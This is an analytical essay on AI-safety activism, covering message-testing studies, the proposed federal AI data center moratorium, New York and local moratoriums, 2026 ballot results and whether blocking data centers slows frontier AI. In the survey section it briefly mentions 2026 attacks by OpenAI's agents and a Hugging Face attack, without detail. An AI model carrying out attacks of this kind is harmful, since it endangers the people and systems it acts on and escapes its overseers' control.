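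Environmental damage was the strongest argument in one trial, and extinction was the weakest. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology entrepreneur, gives some of the scores on an index that sets the strongest argument at 100. Job losses scored 58, damage to human relationships 38 and extinction 14. Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure is for all the arguments combined.

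The index ranks the arguments but doesn't measure how far any of them moved people. If zero on the index means no effect, and the environmental argument made 10 percent more people willing to act, the extinction argument would have added 1.4 percent. If the environmental argument added only 2 percent, the extinction argument would have added about 0.3 percent, and the gap between first and last place would hardly matter to a campaigner.

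Chance could explain part of the order too. If each person read one argument and the groups were equal, about 315 people read each. With a quarter of them signing the petition, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 7 percentage points. Messages seldom have effects that big. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel and colleagues (2026) tested ten well-known climate messages on 13,544 Americans, and the six that worked best shifted attitudes by 1 to 4 points. A graded scale of willingness picks up smaller differences than a yes-or-no signature. Extinction therefore probably did do worse than the environment, but the order of arguments with similar scores is much less certain.

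### Anger

Social Change Lab also found that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. According to the LessWrong post, anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people responded more to harms that were already arriving and to harms that threatened others they felt responsible for.

The researchers could randomly assign which argument people read, but not how angry it made them. People who were already inclined to protest may get angry more easily when they read about a data center, in which case making a calm person angry wouldn't lead that person to protest. Voelkel and colleagues had a similar problem with their climate messages. The best ones changed several attitudes at once, so the researchers couldn't tell which change had made them persuasive.

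Other climate research suggests that anger may not be the best motivator. Stanford's Climate Cognition Lab tested 17 approaches on 31,324 US residents and found that positive messages did most to encourage collective action, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict the British trial, since people can be angry at a company and still hopeful about beating it. Sherman told Transformer that the task was less about persuading people that superintelligence is bad than "about persuading people that they can make a difference."

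An extinction argument can also make people angry if it names someone to blame. Sherman makes the argument by asking why companies are building systems that they can't control and that experts say could kill everybody. Some people already feel this kind of resentment. In *UK Compass*, a study of British opinion, a former teacher in Lancashire says of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." The extinction argument scored low in one trial, but a version aimed at the companies might do better.

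### What the researchers stood to gain

Social Change Lab had reasons to welcome this result. Its founder, James Özden, worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, and the Climate Emergency Fund is among its recent donors. The Lab wrote in Truthout that the findings "should concentrate the minds of climate organizers and funders alike." Before it ran the trial, it had also called anger the most obvious of five ingredients of a successful movement, in a June 2025 essay for Waging Nonviolence.

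But the Lab also wanted to work for the people who fear extinction. Its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, asked for $52,750 to produce evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately, and promised advice to at least two large AI advocacy organizations. Those clients would have welcomed a finding that messages about extinction worked. If the Lab's interests biased its findings, it was probably toward showing that the choice of message matters a great deal, because an organization that advises campaigns on messaging has little to sell if all messages work about equally well.

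### From a signature to a march

The first risk the proposal lists is that messages that work in a controlled setting will fail to mobilize anyone outside it. A signature on the petition is better evidence than a stated intention, but signing takes very little effort for people who have just spent several minutes reading about the problem. Voelkel and colleagues measured a more costly action, donating to environmental causes, and found that none of their ten messages increased donations.

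People are also poor judges of what will move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a field experiment that three researchers ran with Extinction Rebellion, reaching more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. They advertised local climate events with either an urgent command or a polite invitation, and varied the pictures. The messages that motivated people differed from those that people said would motivate them.

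The LessWrong post argues that real behavior matches the trial's results anyway. About 300 people came to PauseAI's London march in February 2026, while a petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But this compares marching with signing, and the 2025 statement against superintelligence has collected far more signatures than any town's petition could. The Pennsylvania residents also had local officials who could refuse the project, which must explain some of their success. A better argument about extinction wouldn't give PauseAI a nearby decision to influence.

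A more basic limit of the trial is that its participants signed for AI regulation in general, not for a pause. Someone who signed because of water use has not shown any interest in limiting training runs, which an alliance with the pause movement would require.

### What worries people and what moves them

The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that studies public opinion on AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries for its 2025 report. Extinction ranked last among their concerns in every demographic group. Respondents worried most about AI replacing human relationships, followed by job loss, according to the LessWrong post. Women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, according to Transformer.

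These rankings of worries are a poor guide to which issues move people to act. Relationships topped the list of worries but scored only 38 in the British trial, well behind the environment. In Social Change Lab research, also reported by Transformer, autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, but they did not come first when the Lab measured willingness to act. People can fear these weapons without knowing what to do about them. Extinction is the exception, since it came last both as a worry and as a reason to act.

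In another discouraging result for the pause movement, the report found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, even though campaigners were talking about it more. But 70 percent of respondents wanted humans kept in control of decisions, so the low figure may partly reflect how the question described the danger. The survey also came before the attacks by OpenAI's agents in 2026, which made losing control less hypothetical.

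Two members of the foundation's staff then helped test messages on 1,063 people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people and extinction the least, again in every demographic group. Some of the same people worked on the Seismic report, so this confirmation of its findings is only partly independent. Campaigners would also draw a different lesson from the British trial, where job losses did much worse than the environment. The two studies' findings on children may be more consistent. As the LessWrong post points out, the trial's argument about relationships didn't cover children who confide in AI companions, and 69 percent of parents in the five countries worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI.

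Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the weakness of extinction as an argument. People avoid thinking about their own deaths. They expect change to be gradual, so they discount a danger that could grow exponentially. They also see no role for themselves, because if everyone dies there is nobody to rescue and nothing for them to do.

The nuclear freeze movement counts against the first of these explanations, because its huge rallies were about a danger that could have killed most of the people who attended. But the protesters already knew that the bombs existed and worked, so they didn't have to believe a forecast about technology. The other two explanations therefore seem more promising. If either is right, extinction arguments could move more people to act as AI systems do more alarming things in public.

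### Evidence that favors extinction warnings

The extinction argument doesn't rank first in any of these tests, but some evidence is more favorable to it. In 2025 the researchers Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the complaint, common among groups such as AlgorithmWatch, that warnings about extinction distract people from harms happening now. Across experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, the warnings made participants more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms, according to the LessWrong post. The warnings therefore don't seem to hurt other campaigns.

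The pause movement has the opposite worry, that talk of water use and job losses will crowd out talk of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's result is mildly reassuring here, because it suggests that people don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers. But it doesn't prove that talk of present harms leaves concern about extinction intact. Present harms are easier to picture and might hold people's attention better than a forecast. Rallies also have limited speaking time, and a bill's sponsors will fight for only so many clauses, so extinction can be left out of both even if people fear it as much as before.

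An older experiment suggests that vivid stories about individual victims could make the warnings stronger. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about harm from AI. Every story raised their concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than stories that relied on statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Extinction is hard to write about this way, though a writer could follow one family through a disaster that kills everyone. The experiment measured only concern, so it can't show whether readers would have acted.

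Who delivers the warning also matters. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes an American test that cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, on the theory that people would believe AI company heads about the danger of their own products. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives didn't, which is a problem for a movement that needs a Republican president to sign a treaty.

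Politicians may respond to the extinction argument differently from the public. ControlAI, with a team of three, persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures. The LessWrong post credits the extinction argument with that success, though it opposes leading with extinction in public. Legislators can ask questions even in a short briefing, and they have power to act that worried citizens lack.

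### Many people a little, or a few people a lot

Most message tests report an average, which can hide the people a small movement most needs. In a hypothetical test, campaigners show an argument about water to 10,000 people and one about extinction to another 10,000, then ask everyone to rate their willingness to act from 0 to 10.

| | Water | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| People moved | 4,000 | 100 |
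| Rise in willingness for each of them | 1 point | 8 points |
| Average rise across all 10,000 | 0.4 points | 0.08 points |
| Share of those moved who later march | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2 |
| Marchers | 20 | 50 |

The water argument looks five times as strong on average, yet the extinction argument produces more marchers. This would be hard to detect in a trial the size of Social Change Lab's, because a group of 315 people would include only about three who were strongly moved. But the example depends heavily on the marching rates. The water argument would produce more marchers if more than 1 in 80 of the people it moved came.

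A single article won Sherman over, so such people exist, but there is less evidence that they are common. Far fewer than half of the British people who signed up in September marched in November.

A petition to a senator benefits from wide, shallow support, but PauseAI's theory of change relies on small groups of people who will keep running local chapters for years. The Freedom Summer study that its leaders cite also suggests that arguments have limited power in either case, since friendships strongly influenced who took part. A campaign that used the weaker argument but introduced its new members to each other might well do better than one that used the stronger argument and didn't introduce them.

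### Results that would count against each camp

In a better experiment, researchers would invite people to join a real campaign, using arguments assigned at random, then record months later who still came to meetings and what they asked politicians to do.

The case for a movement that asks only for a pause would be weak if people recruited through extinction warnings dropped out as fast as everyone else, because the movement would be smaller but no more committed. Existing tests are already evidence against a stronger version of that case, in which extinction warnings alone win over the general public. Repeating them now would provide stronger evidence, since the British trial took place before the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's warning, and news can quickly change people's reactions. When the scandal over Grok, a chatbot that people had used to make fake nude images, was at its height,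 anger about child safety rose sharply in that week's written answers from the trial's participants.

The case for the alliance view would be weaker if, six months after joining over water or jobs, people were no more likely to support a limit on training than people nobody had contacted. Annenberg's polls are weak evidence of this, since opposition to data centers rose while opinions of AI did not change. But those polls tracked the general public, and an alliance hopes to persuade people who come to its meetings.

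Leicht's prediction would look weaker if people who don't fear extinction still defended the parts of a bill that deal with it. Engagious found some support for this possibility. Respondents backed six policies, including stronger export controls on AI chips and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. But agreeing with an export control in a survey is easy, and Leicht's prediction is about what people will insist on when a bill is being negotiated. A better test would be whether members who joined over water or jobs opposed a bill after its sponsors dropped the export controls.

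## What voters and legislatures demanded in 2026

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez presented the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Most of the bill's provisions are about jobs, electricity bills and the terms on which companies may build. Congress has not begun to bargain over it, so the text still contains chip export controls and shows what one demand for a pause looked like before any compromise.

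### The federal moratorium bill

The bill would stop companies from building new AI data centers and from upgrading existing ones. Work could not "commence or proceed" once the bill became law, so developers would also have to stop work on half-built sites. The bill defines AI data centers so broadly that it would also cover many sites that nobody uses for AI.

The ban on upgrades could affect frontier AI more than its short mention in the bill suggests. The bill's definition of a data center includes server racks, so a company that replaced old racks with ones holding newer chips would probably break the law. It could keep training models on its existing hardware, because the bill sets no limit on training.

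To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that met eight conditions and explicitly lifted the ban. The laws would have to require the federal government to approve AI products before companies release them, protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, and give workers a share of the wealth it creates. The other five conditions apply to future data centers, which could not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the climate or environment, receive subsidies or open without local consent, and would have to create union jobs.

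Only the first condition deals with extinction. It would require federal reviewers to make sure that products did not threaten anything on a list that ends with "the future of humanity". But a review before release would not cover models that a company used only internally to build stronger ones. Leicht expected a coalition to accept a law with this kind of gap after some bargaining, but the first draft already had it.

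A later Congress could also pass a law lifting the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, so they are better read as the sponsors' demands in return for letting construction resume. This is close to Jacobin's idea of the moratorium as leverage.

While the ban lasted, the Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each AI data center's water, energy, emissions, cooling chemicals, noise, wages and jobs, among other things. The Secretary could issue subpoenas and send inspectors to check the information. The bill doesn't task inspectors with counting chips or asking what a company is training, both of which PauseAI's treaty would require.

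Extinction gets more attention in the bill's findings, which open the bill and explain its purpose but impose no duties, than in its conditions. Six of the findings' ten examples of the danger of unchecked AI are about jobs, and only one is plainly about extinction, Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out." A second list, of calls for regulation and pauses, includes the 2023 open letter, the 2025 statement against superintelligence, and Demis Hassabis's support for a conditional pause, which Michaël Trazzi had counted as a success of his hunger strike. Although the pause movement's arguments take up much of the findings, most of the conditions are other groups' demands.

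The export controls are much broader than a ban on selling advanced chips to China. From the day the bill became law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to block exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for large-scale AI to any country without laws "comparable" to those that would end the American moratorium. Congress would not have passed those laws yet, and presumably no other country would have either, so Britain and Japan would lose access along with China. To regain access, a country might need rules on union labor and local consent as well as on the safety of AI products. A country that had agreed to halt frontier training but lacked the labor rules might not qualify, though the word "comparable" gives the Secretary some discretion.

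This answers the objection that companies would build abroad with American chips, but it would give many hardware companies and most American allies a reason to lobby against the clause. The bill also doesn't direct the president to negotiate with anyone, so other countries would have no treaty to sign and would have to respond to the embargo by copying American law.

Congress has shown little interest so far. At the end of August, Sanders was still the Senate bill's only sponsor, and it had not left committee, according to LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) has the same provisions as Sanders's bill, but Ocasio-Cortez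 presented it differently. Her statement, published by her office as *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), began with government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and data center construction. The bill is vague enough about its main purpose to fit both presentations.

Sanders put the pause movement's top demand in a separate bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. This protects the ban from bargaining over water and wages, but it also means Congress could pass the construction moratorium and ignore the ban, which is roughly the outcome Leicht fears.

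### New York's moratorium

New York went further than Congress on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the first statewide moratorium on large data centers. Under her order, the state's environmental agency stops reviewing applications to build or expand data centers that can use at least 50 megawatts, unless the application was already complete that day. According to National Law Review's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), the order exempts data centers that mainly serve manufacturing, research, education or medical care, and it doesn't cover permits from local governments.

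The pause lasts a year, while another agency studies how data centers affect electricity, water, air, noise and disadvantaged communities. Hochul's stated reasons were rising utility bills and the depletion of natural resources, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026). She addressed advanced AI separately that day by announcing a new state office, which would start by giving developers a way to report critical safety incidents under a state AI transparency law from the year before. New York therefore responded to the danger of frontier AI with reporting rules rather than with the moratorium.

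The order also prepares for construction to resume. A state agency will advise towns on how to get money from developers for needs such as childcare and energy costs. Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026), a critical account in a libertarian magazine, adds that developers may have to pay into a fund for the electricity grid and an insurance pool. By October Hochul was suggesting that companies pay communities $1 million per megawatt, according to WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan* (2026). She said data centers should go only where communities want them. A company with enough money could therefore build as much as before if it paid communities that were willing to host its data centers.

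The state legislature had already passed its own one-year moratorium in early June. It would apply to data centers starting at 20 megawatts instead of 50, and it adds environmental assessments, separate electricity and water rates, and labor protections, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. Projects already under construction would not be affected, according to TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers*. By late November, Hochul had not signed or vetoed the bill.

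But Hochul had just vetoed a bill, passed almost unanimously, that would have made AI platforms warn users that answers may be inaccurate. Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other companies had lobbied against it, and Hochul said it was too broad and might violate free-speech protections, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). Her legal objection may be sound. Still, she had made the data center moratorium a key part of her campaign and rejected a very mild rule on AI itself, so politicians who pause construction won't necessarily regulate the technology.

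### One town's ban

The town board of East Fishkill, in the Hudson Valley, adopted a three-year moratorium in June, a month before Hochul acted. The moratorium followed an outcry over a possible one-gigawatt data center, which could have been the largest in the state. Under Hochul's proposal, a project that size would owe the community $1 billion, at $1 million per megawatt.

Josh Morgenthau, who owns a farm there, told WAMC that the farm's aquifer had run dry before and that he had needed to truck in water. He also worried about a nearby creek and electricity costs. When Ocasio-Cortez visited in October, she too talked about the strain on electricity bills, although her own legislation mentions the future of humanity.

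The table compares these measures.

| Measure | What it stops | How it ends | What it does about advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill (not passed) | Building or upgrading AI data centers | A later law lifts it, ideally after meeting eight conditions | Federal approval of products before release; export controls |
| Hochul's order (in force) | State environmental permits from 50 megawatts | After one year | Nothing in the moratorium; a separate office takes incident reports |
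| New York legislature's bill (awaiting the governor) | State environmental permits from 20 megawatts | After one year | No known provision |
| East Fishkill's moratorium (in force) | Data centers in the town | After three years | No known provision |

The measures closest to being enforceable are the least concerned with advanced AI. This looks like the outcome Leicht predicted, but it came about differently. He expected the broader opposition to join a campaign about extinction and rewrite its demand. In New York, local people and legislators wrote their own pause for different reasons and didn't need the pause movement's votes or ideas, so the meaning of "pause" is changing without a dispute over the text.

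### Other states

State politicians elsewhere have also focused on resources and costs. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April, before New York's, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it. According to Reason, 15 states were considering bans by July, up from the 12 that Understanding AI reported in the spring.

California regulated data centers without imposing a moratorium. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven laws that require data centers to report their energy and water use and are meant to keep their costs off other customers' bills. One law limits exemptions from environmental review but also creates a faster review for qualifying projects, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Comprehensive Regulatory Framework for Data Centers* (2026). Some data centers could therefore open sooner.

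In Illinois, environmental groups, the data center industry and unions have been negotiating for months over the POWER Act, a 638-page bill on data centers. Talks broke down again in the legislature's session after the November election. CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026) describes disputes over water, payments to communities, and whether data centers may run diesel generators to stay online around the clock. The bill's House sponsor, Robyn Gabel, said "everything" remained to be settled.

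Environmental advocates blamed proposals from both the unions and the industry. Groups that protest together can want opposite things from a bill, especially when construction work is at stake. The disputes CBS News described did not involve frontier AI, so a safety campaigner seeking limits on training would have had little to offer either side in the talks.

### The local votes in November

On 3 November dozens of communities voted directly on data centers, and almost every restriction passed. The reported totals vary, partly because officials were still counting. CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026) reported on the afternoon after the election that 38 restrictions had passed. *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (Arria, 2026) cited CNBC's count of 40 out of 41, and FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026)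 later reported 44.

Slade, Stockton and colleagues at More Perfect Union, an advocacy outlet, reported the highest count, with 44 of 47 measures passed. But they also wrote that all but one had passed and that eight were still undecided, so their 44 may include measures that were ahead but not yet decided. Trackers may also disagree about which questions count as restrictions. These differences change the result little, since the pass rate is 94 percent on one count and 98 percent on the other.

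The known exception is Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people that voted for data centers. Ohio, where data centers are already common, approved 21 of the restrictions. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that measures in Sunbury, Pataskala, Urbana, Granville and Trenton won more than 70 percent of the vote. A city charter works like a local constitution, and in Ohio only another vote can amend it. A charter ban therefore isn't really a pause, since no study or safety law would end it automatically.

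These votes are strong evidence of opinion in the towns that held them but weaker evidence of opinion across the country. Slade and colleagues counted 265,967 votes, about 5,700 per measure, and 77 percent were for restrictions. Recent midterm elections have drawn more than 100 million voters, so about one American voter in 400 voted on these measures. The towns were also not typical, because data centers mostly reach the ballot where people have already organized against them. An October poll by Ohio Northern University found that 57 percent of adults across Ohio supported legal restrictions, a clear majority but well below the support in those five cities and villages.

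### Texas, Ohio and Georgia

Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centers won governors' races in three states that Republicans had long controlled, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Mansoor's *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (2026) reports that the new governors of Texas, Ohio and Georgia all promised moratoriums on data center construction.

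In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after calling for an immediate moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Abbott had earlier encouraged the industry to come to the state, but then paused new data center connections to the power grid during an energy audit. Because both candidates supported some kind of pause, Hinojosa's victory is hard to read as simply a vote for one.

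In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms won after calling for a statewide pause on data center construction. The Democrats' less prominent win on the Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, may matter more. They gained a third seat on the five-member commission, which gave them control of it for the first time since 1996. Higher electricity bills had helped them win the first two seats in 2025. The commission can change what data centers pay for power, but it has no authority over what companies train in them.

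Voters sent their clearest message about data centers in Ohio's Senate race. In his ads, Sherrod Brown called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", and Brown won 50 percent to 45.1. President Trump, who endorsed Husted, had said communities that reject data centers would end up "backwards and poor."

Keith Durkin, who directs Ohio Northern University's civics institute, told FOX 2 Detroit that it was "difficult to draw a direct causal line" from data centers to candidates' losses. He thought voters' concern about data centers was tied to the cost of living, utility bills and taxes. Ruddock, who welcomed the results, also pointed out that one issue rarely decides a statewide race. Voters also cared about groceries, corruption and immigration enforcement. In a year when Democrats won almost everywhere, a Democrat with no position on data centers might have won many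 of the same races.

More Perfect Union's list of successful candidates doesn't show whether supporting a federal data center moratorium helped them win. Slade and colleagues found at least 47 people who won seats in Congress after supporting one, including 17 who took seats from Republicans, but they don't say how many supporters lost or how other Democrats did in similar districts. A better test would compare the swing to Democrats in places facing a new data center with the swing in otherwise similar places. Until someone does this, the safest conclusion is that promising a moratorium didn't stop Democrats from winning, even in Texas. Politicians will probably take note of that, whatever caused the victories.

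On 5 November, OpenAI asked lawmakers for new rules to build trust between communities and companies, and promised to pay the full cost of its data centers' electricity and infrastructure. Paying these costs would address the most common complaint about electricity bills without slowing the development of its models.

### What the super PACs bought

The AI industry had spent heavily to prevent results like these. The super PAC Leading the Future has received money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who later signed its proposal to limit superintelligence. Its network spent millions on races from South Carolina to Arizona and had "little to show for it", in Ruddock's words. One affiliate, Build American AI, spent heavily in Ohio, where voters approved 21 restrictions anyway. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds data centers, gave nearly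 $7 million to support Husted, according to Slade and colleagues.

This is evidence that industry money can't easily save data centers once voters dislike them, but it may still be useful elsewhere. A company may have more success lobbying a governor about a technical bill, as in New York, than persuading the public to welcome a large building that uses a lot of power.

Brad Carson's safety-minded super PAC can count Representative Valerie Foushee's narrow primary win in North Carolina's fourth district as a success, but she also had other backers and the advantages of incumbency. One close primary is not enough to compare the group's record with Leading the Future's national record. Even a full list of wins would be misleading, because a super PAC can improve its record by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway.

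Foushee's victory is more useful as evidence about alliances. By supporting her, safety donors helped keep Nida Allam, an ally of Sanders, out of Congress about three weeks before he introduced the moratorium bill. The donors couldn't have known the bill's terms, and they may have preferred an experienced incumbent for reasons unrelated to a pause. But Understanding AI cites Politico reporting that AI risk groups and the Sanders camp sometimes back rival candidates in Democratic primaries, so this was not an isolated case.

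The contest between Scott Wiener and Saikat Chakrabarti for Nancy Pelosi's seat in San Francisco is weaker evidence of a split. Wiener wrote a bill on the safety of frontier models and Chakrabarti used to work for Ocasio-Cortez, but neither fact shows that their supporters disagree about stopping AI. The two races suggest that safety advocates have tended to favor legislators who regulate developers directly. Sanders looks for allies who will take on large companies more generally, and a candidate can easily meet only one of these criteria.

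### The new Congress

The moratorium bills and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act will expire if they haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January. Their sponsors can then reintroduce them, with or without changes.

They should find more support for the construction ban. Ocasio-Cortez's co-sponsors could grow from nine to several dozen if all the winners on More Perfect Union's list kept their promises. One newcomer, Will Lawrence of Michigan, co-founded the climate group Sunrise Movement and unseated a Republican. He wants a moratorium on new data centers, rules to protect residents and the environment, and a national program for people who lose their jobs to AI. Michigan's new senator, Abdul El-Sayed, supports a local moratorium in Ypsilanti Township and federal regulation of the industry.

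Several dozen supporters are far too few to enact a moratorium. President Trump would almost certainly veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House if everyone voted. The 47 winners would provide about a sixth of those votes. A bill that fails could still influence what Democrats promise in the 2028 presidential race, so its wording matters.

Lawrence's priorities match most of the bill's conditions, but none of them would require a limit on how companies use unreleased models. The pause movement could ask Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez to add that limit as a ninth condition when they reintroduce the bill. Residents who want lower household bills would have little reason to object, and the request would test whether the movement can influence more than the bill's findings.

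## Whether blocking data centers slows frontier AI

If enough towns refuse data centers, developers will run short of computing power. This would achieve part of a pause, even if the towns didn't intend to slow frontier AI. The size of the effect depends on how much planned computing power the refusals remove and for how long. Published counts of blocked projects don't directly measure either.

### The counts

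According to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, the most widely quoted count, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects worth about $130 billion between January and March 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the same three months.

Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, an AI security company that also sells risk analysis to AI companies. Its lead researcher, Miquel Vila, says no client pays for the project, according to Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). The researchers rely on public documents such as news reports, legal filings and social media, so the totals could rise just because companies propose more data centers or journalists pay more attention to them.

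Data Center Watch sells its project-level data, so outsiders can't easily check whether opposition caused a particular delay. The cause is often debatable. For example, when a developer withdrew a 250-megawatt project in Wake County, North Carolina, it blamed changes to the zoning rules, but residents had also been protesting and signing petitions.

Local opposition blocked fewer data center projects from April to June, 45 worth $68 billion, and the number of opposition groups barely grew, to 843, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

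Heatmap, which counts cancellations separately from delays, found at least 25 cancellations in 2025, up from six in 2024 and two in 2023, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). The 25 projects would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of electricity. Opponents were contesting at least 99 of the 770 data centers then planned, and Heatmap estimated that about 40 percent of projects facing sustained opposition end in cancellation. These figures suggest that opponents would eventually stop about 5 percent of planned projects.

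Two trackers found that data center cancellations rose sharply in 2026. Heatmap had counted at least $260 billion in canceled investment for the year by the end of September, about half of it since July (Random Lengths News, *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026*, 2026). Relae counted only $64 billion from July to September, from 16 projects (McLaren, *Data center cancellations double*, 2026). Only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment, which may explain some of the gap.

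The number of blocked projects is also a poor guide to lost computing power, because small and large projects each count as one. In February the city council of New Brunswick, New Jersey, stopped a data center of 27,000 square feet, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). Officials in Prince William County, Virginia, rejected a project that would have allowed 43 million square feet.

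### Why the sums can't be compared with yearly spending

Tom's Hardware reports that the largest cloud companies expected to make $745 billion in capital investments in 2026. Data Center Watch's $130 billion for the first quarter equals 17 percent of that sum, but it covers several years of spending, because the trackers count a data center's whole planned cost at once and a large one takes years to build and fill with chips.

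Suppose a six-month moratorium delays a $10 billion project that would spend $2 billion a year for five years. A tracker records the full $10 billion as delayed, though only about $1 billion of spending moves from one year to the next and none is lost. Data Center Watch's report for spring 2025 included a $17 billion development near Atlanta that stalled when the county imposed a 180-day moratorium.

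Many blocked projects might have failed anyway. Peter Freed, Meta's former director of energy strategy, told Heatmap he expected only about 10 percent of the projects in progress to ever be completed. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate found no signs of construction for up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due to open that year, although data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), the causes of delay included shortages of power and grid equipment as well as local opposition.

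Construction figures are a more direct test, and so far they show little effect. US data center capacity under construction grew by 48 percent between December 2025 and June 2026, according to the real estate firm Cushman & Wakefield, quoted in CNA's *AI data center boom faces backlash at US ballot box* (2026). Data Center Watch counted 120 projects blocked or delayed in roughly the same period. However, developers presumably won approval for much of that construction before 2026, so this year's refusals would mainly reduce the number of data centers in 2027 and 2028.

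### What happens to a blocked project

When a data center is blocked, some developers build a smaller version and others sue. Palm Beach County, Florida, refused in July 2026 to let a site called Project Tango expand into a large AI data center, but construction continued under approvals from 2016 (Lopez, 2026, *Palm Beach County denies Project Tango expansion*). Hill County, Texas, rescinded a one-year ban on data centers in rural areas after a developer sued (TechRadar, *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*).

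Many blocked projects probably move. Baron Fung of the market research firm Dell'Oro expected developers to respond to Ohio's bans by building elsewhere, CNA reported. Some supporters of the bans would be content with that. Matt Sforza, a teacher in Sunbury, Ohio, planned to support his town's ban but said of data centers, "I think we kind of need them." He objected to putting them next to schools and houses, according to *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America's AI Boom*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times.

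Moving projects elsewhere is getting harder, though. More than 300 cities, towns and counties have imposed bans or moratoriums, according to Jefferson Public Radio, some before any developer had proposed building there. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes a moratorium in Superior, Wisconsin, that followed Google's proposal for a data center in a neighboring town across the state line. Independence County, Arkansas, had no specific proposal when it adopted a moratorium that runs through 2031.

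Developers who go abroad meet opposition there too. The research firm STL Partners estimates that public opposition has disrupted about $42 billion of investment in Europe, compared with $77 billion in the United States, according to The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects*. Scotland has frozen planning permission for the largest new data centers. Such opposition would slow the move abroad that Leicht fears, but not necessarily prevent it.

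A developer can also offer to generate its own electricity. This weakens the complaint about household bills and, in parts of the United States, avoids a five-to-seven-year wait for a grid connection. S&P Global reports that about 55 gigawatts of new colocated capacity is in the early stages of construction in North America. But many of these projects burn natural gas, which gives neighbors a new reason to object. In DeSoto County, Florida, a developer promised to run its data centers on gas without drawing on the local grid. County commissioners still turned down two rezoning requests on consecutive nights in October, according to WGCU's *DeSoto data center proposal blocked again Wednesday night* (2026). The county's planning director complained that the company had provided no operational details.

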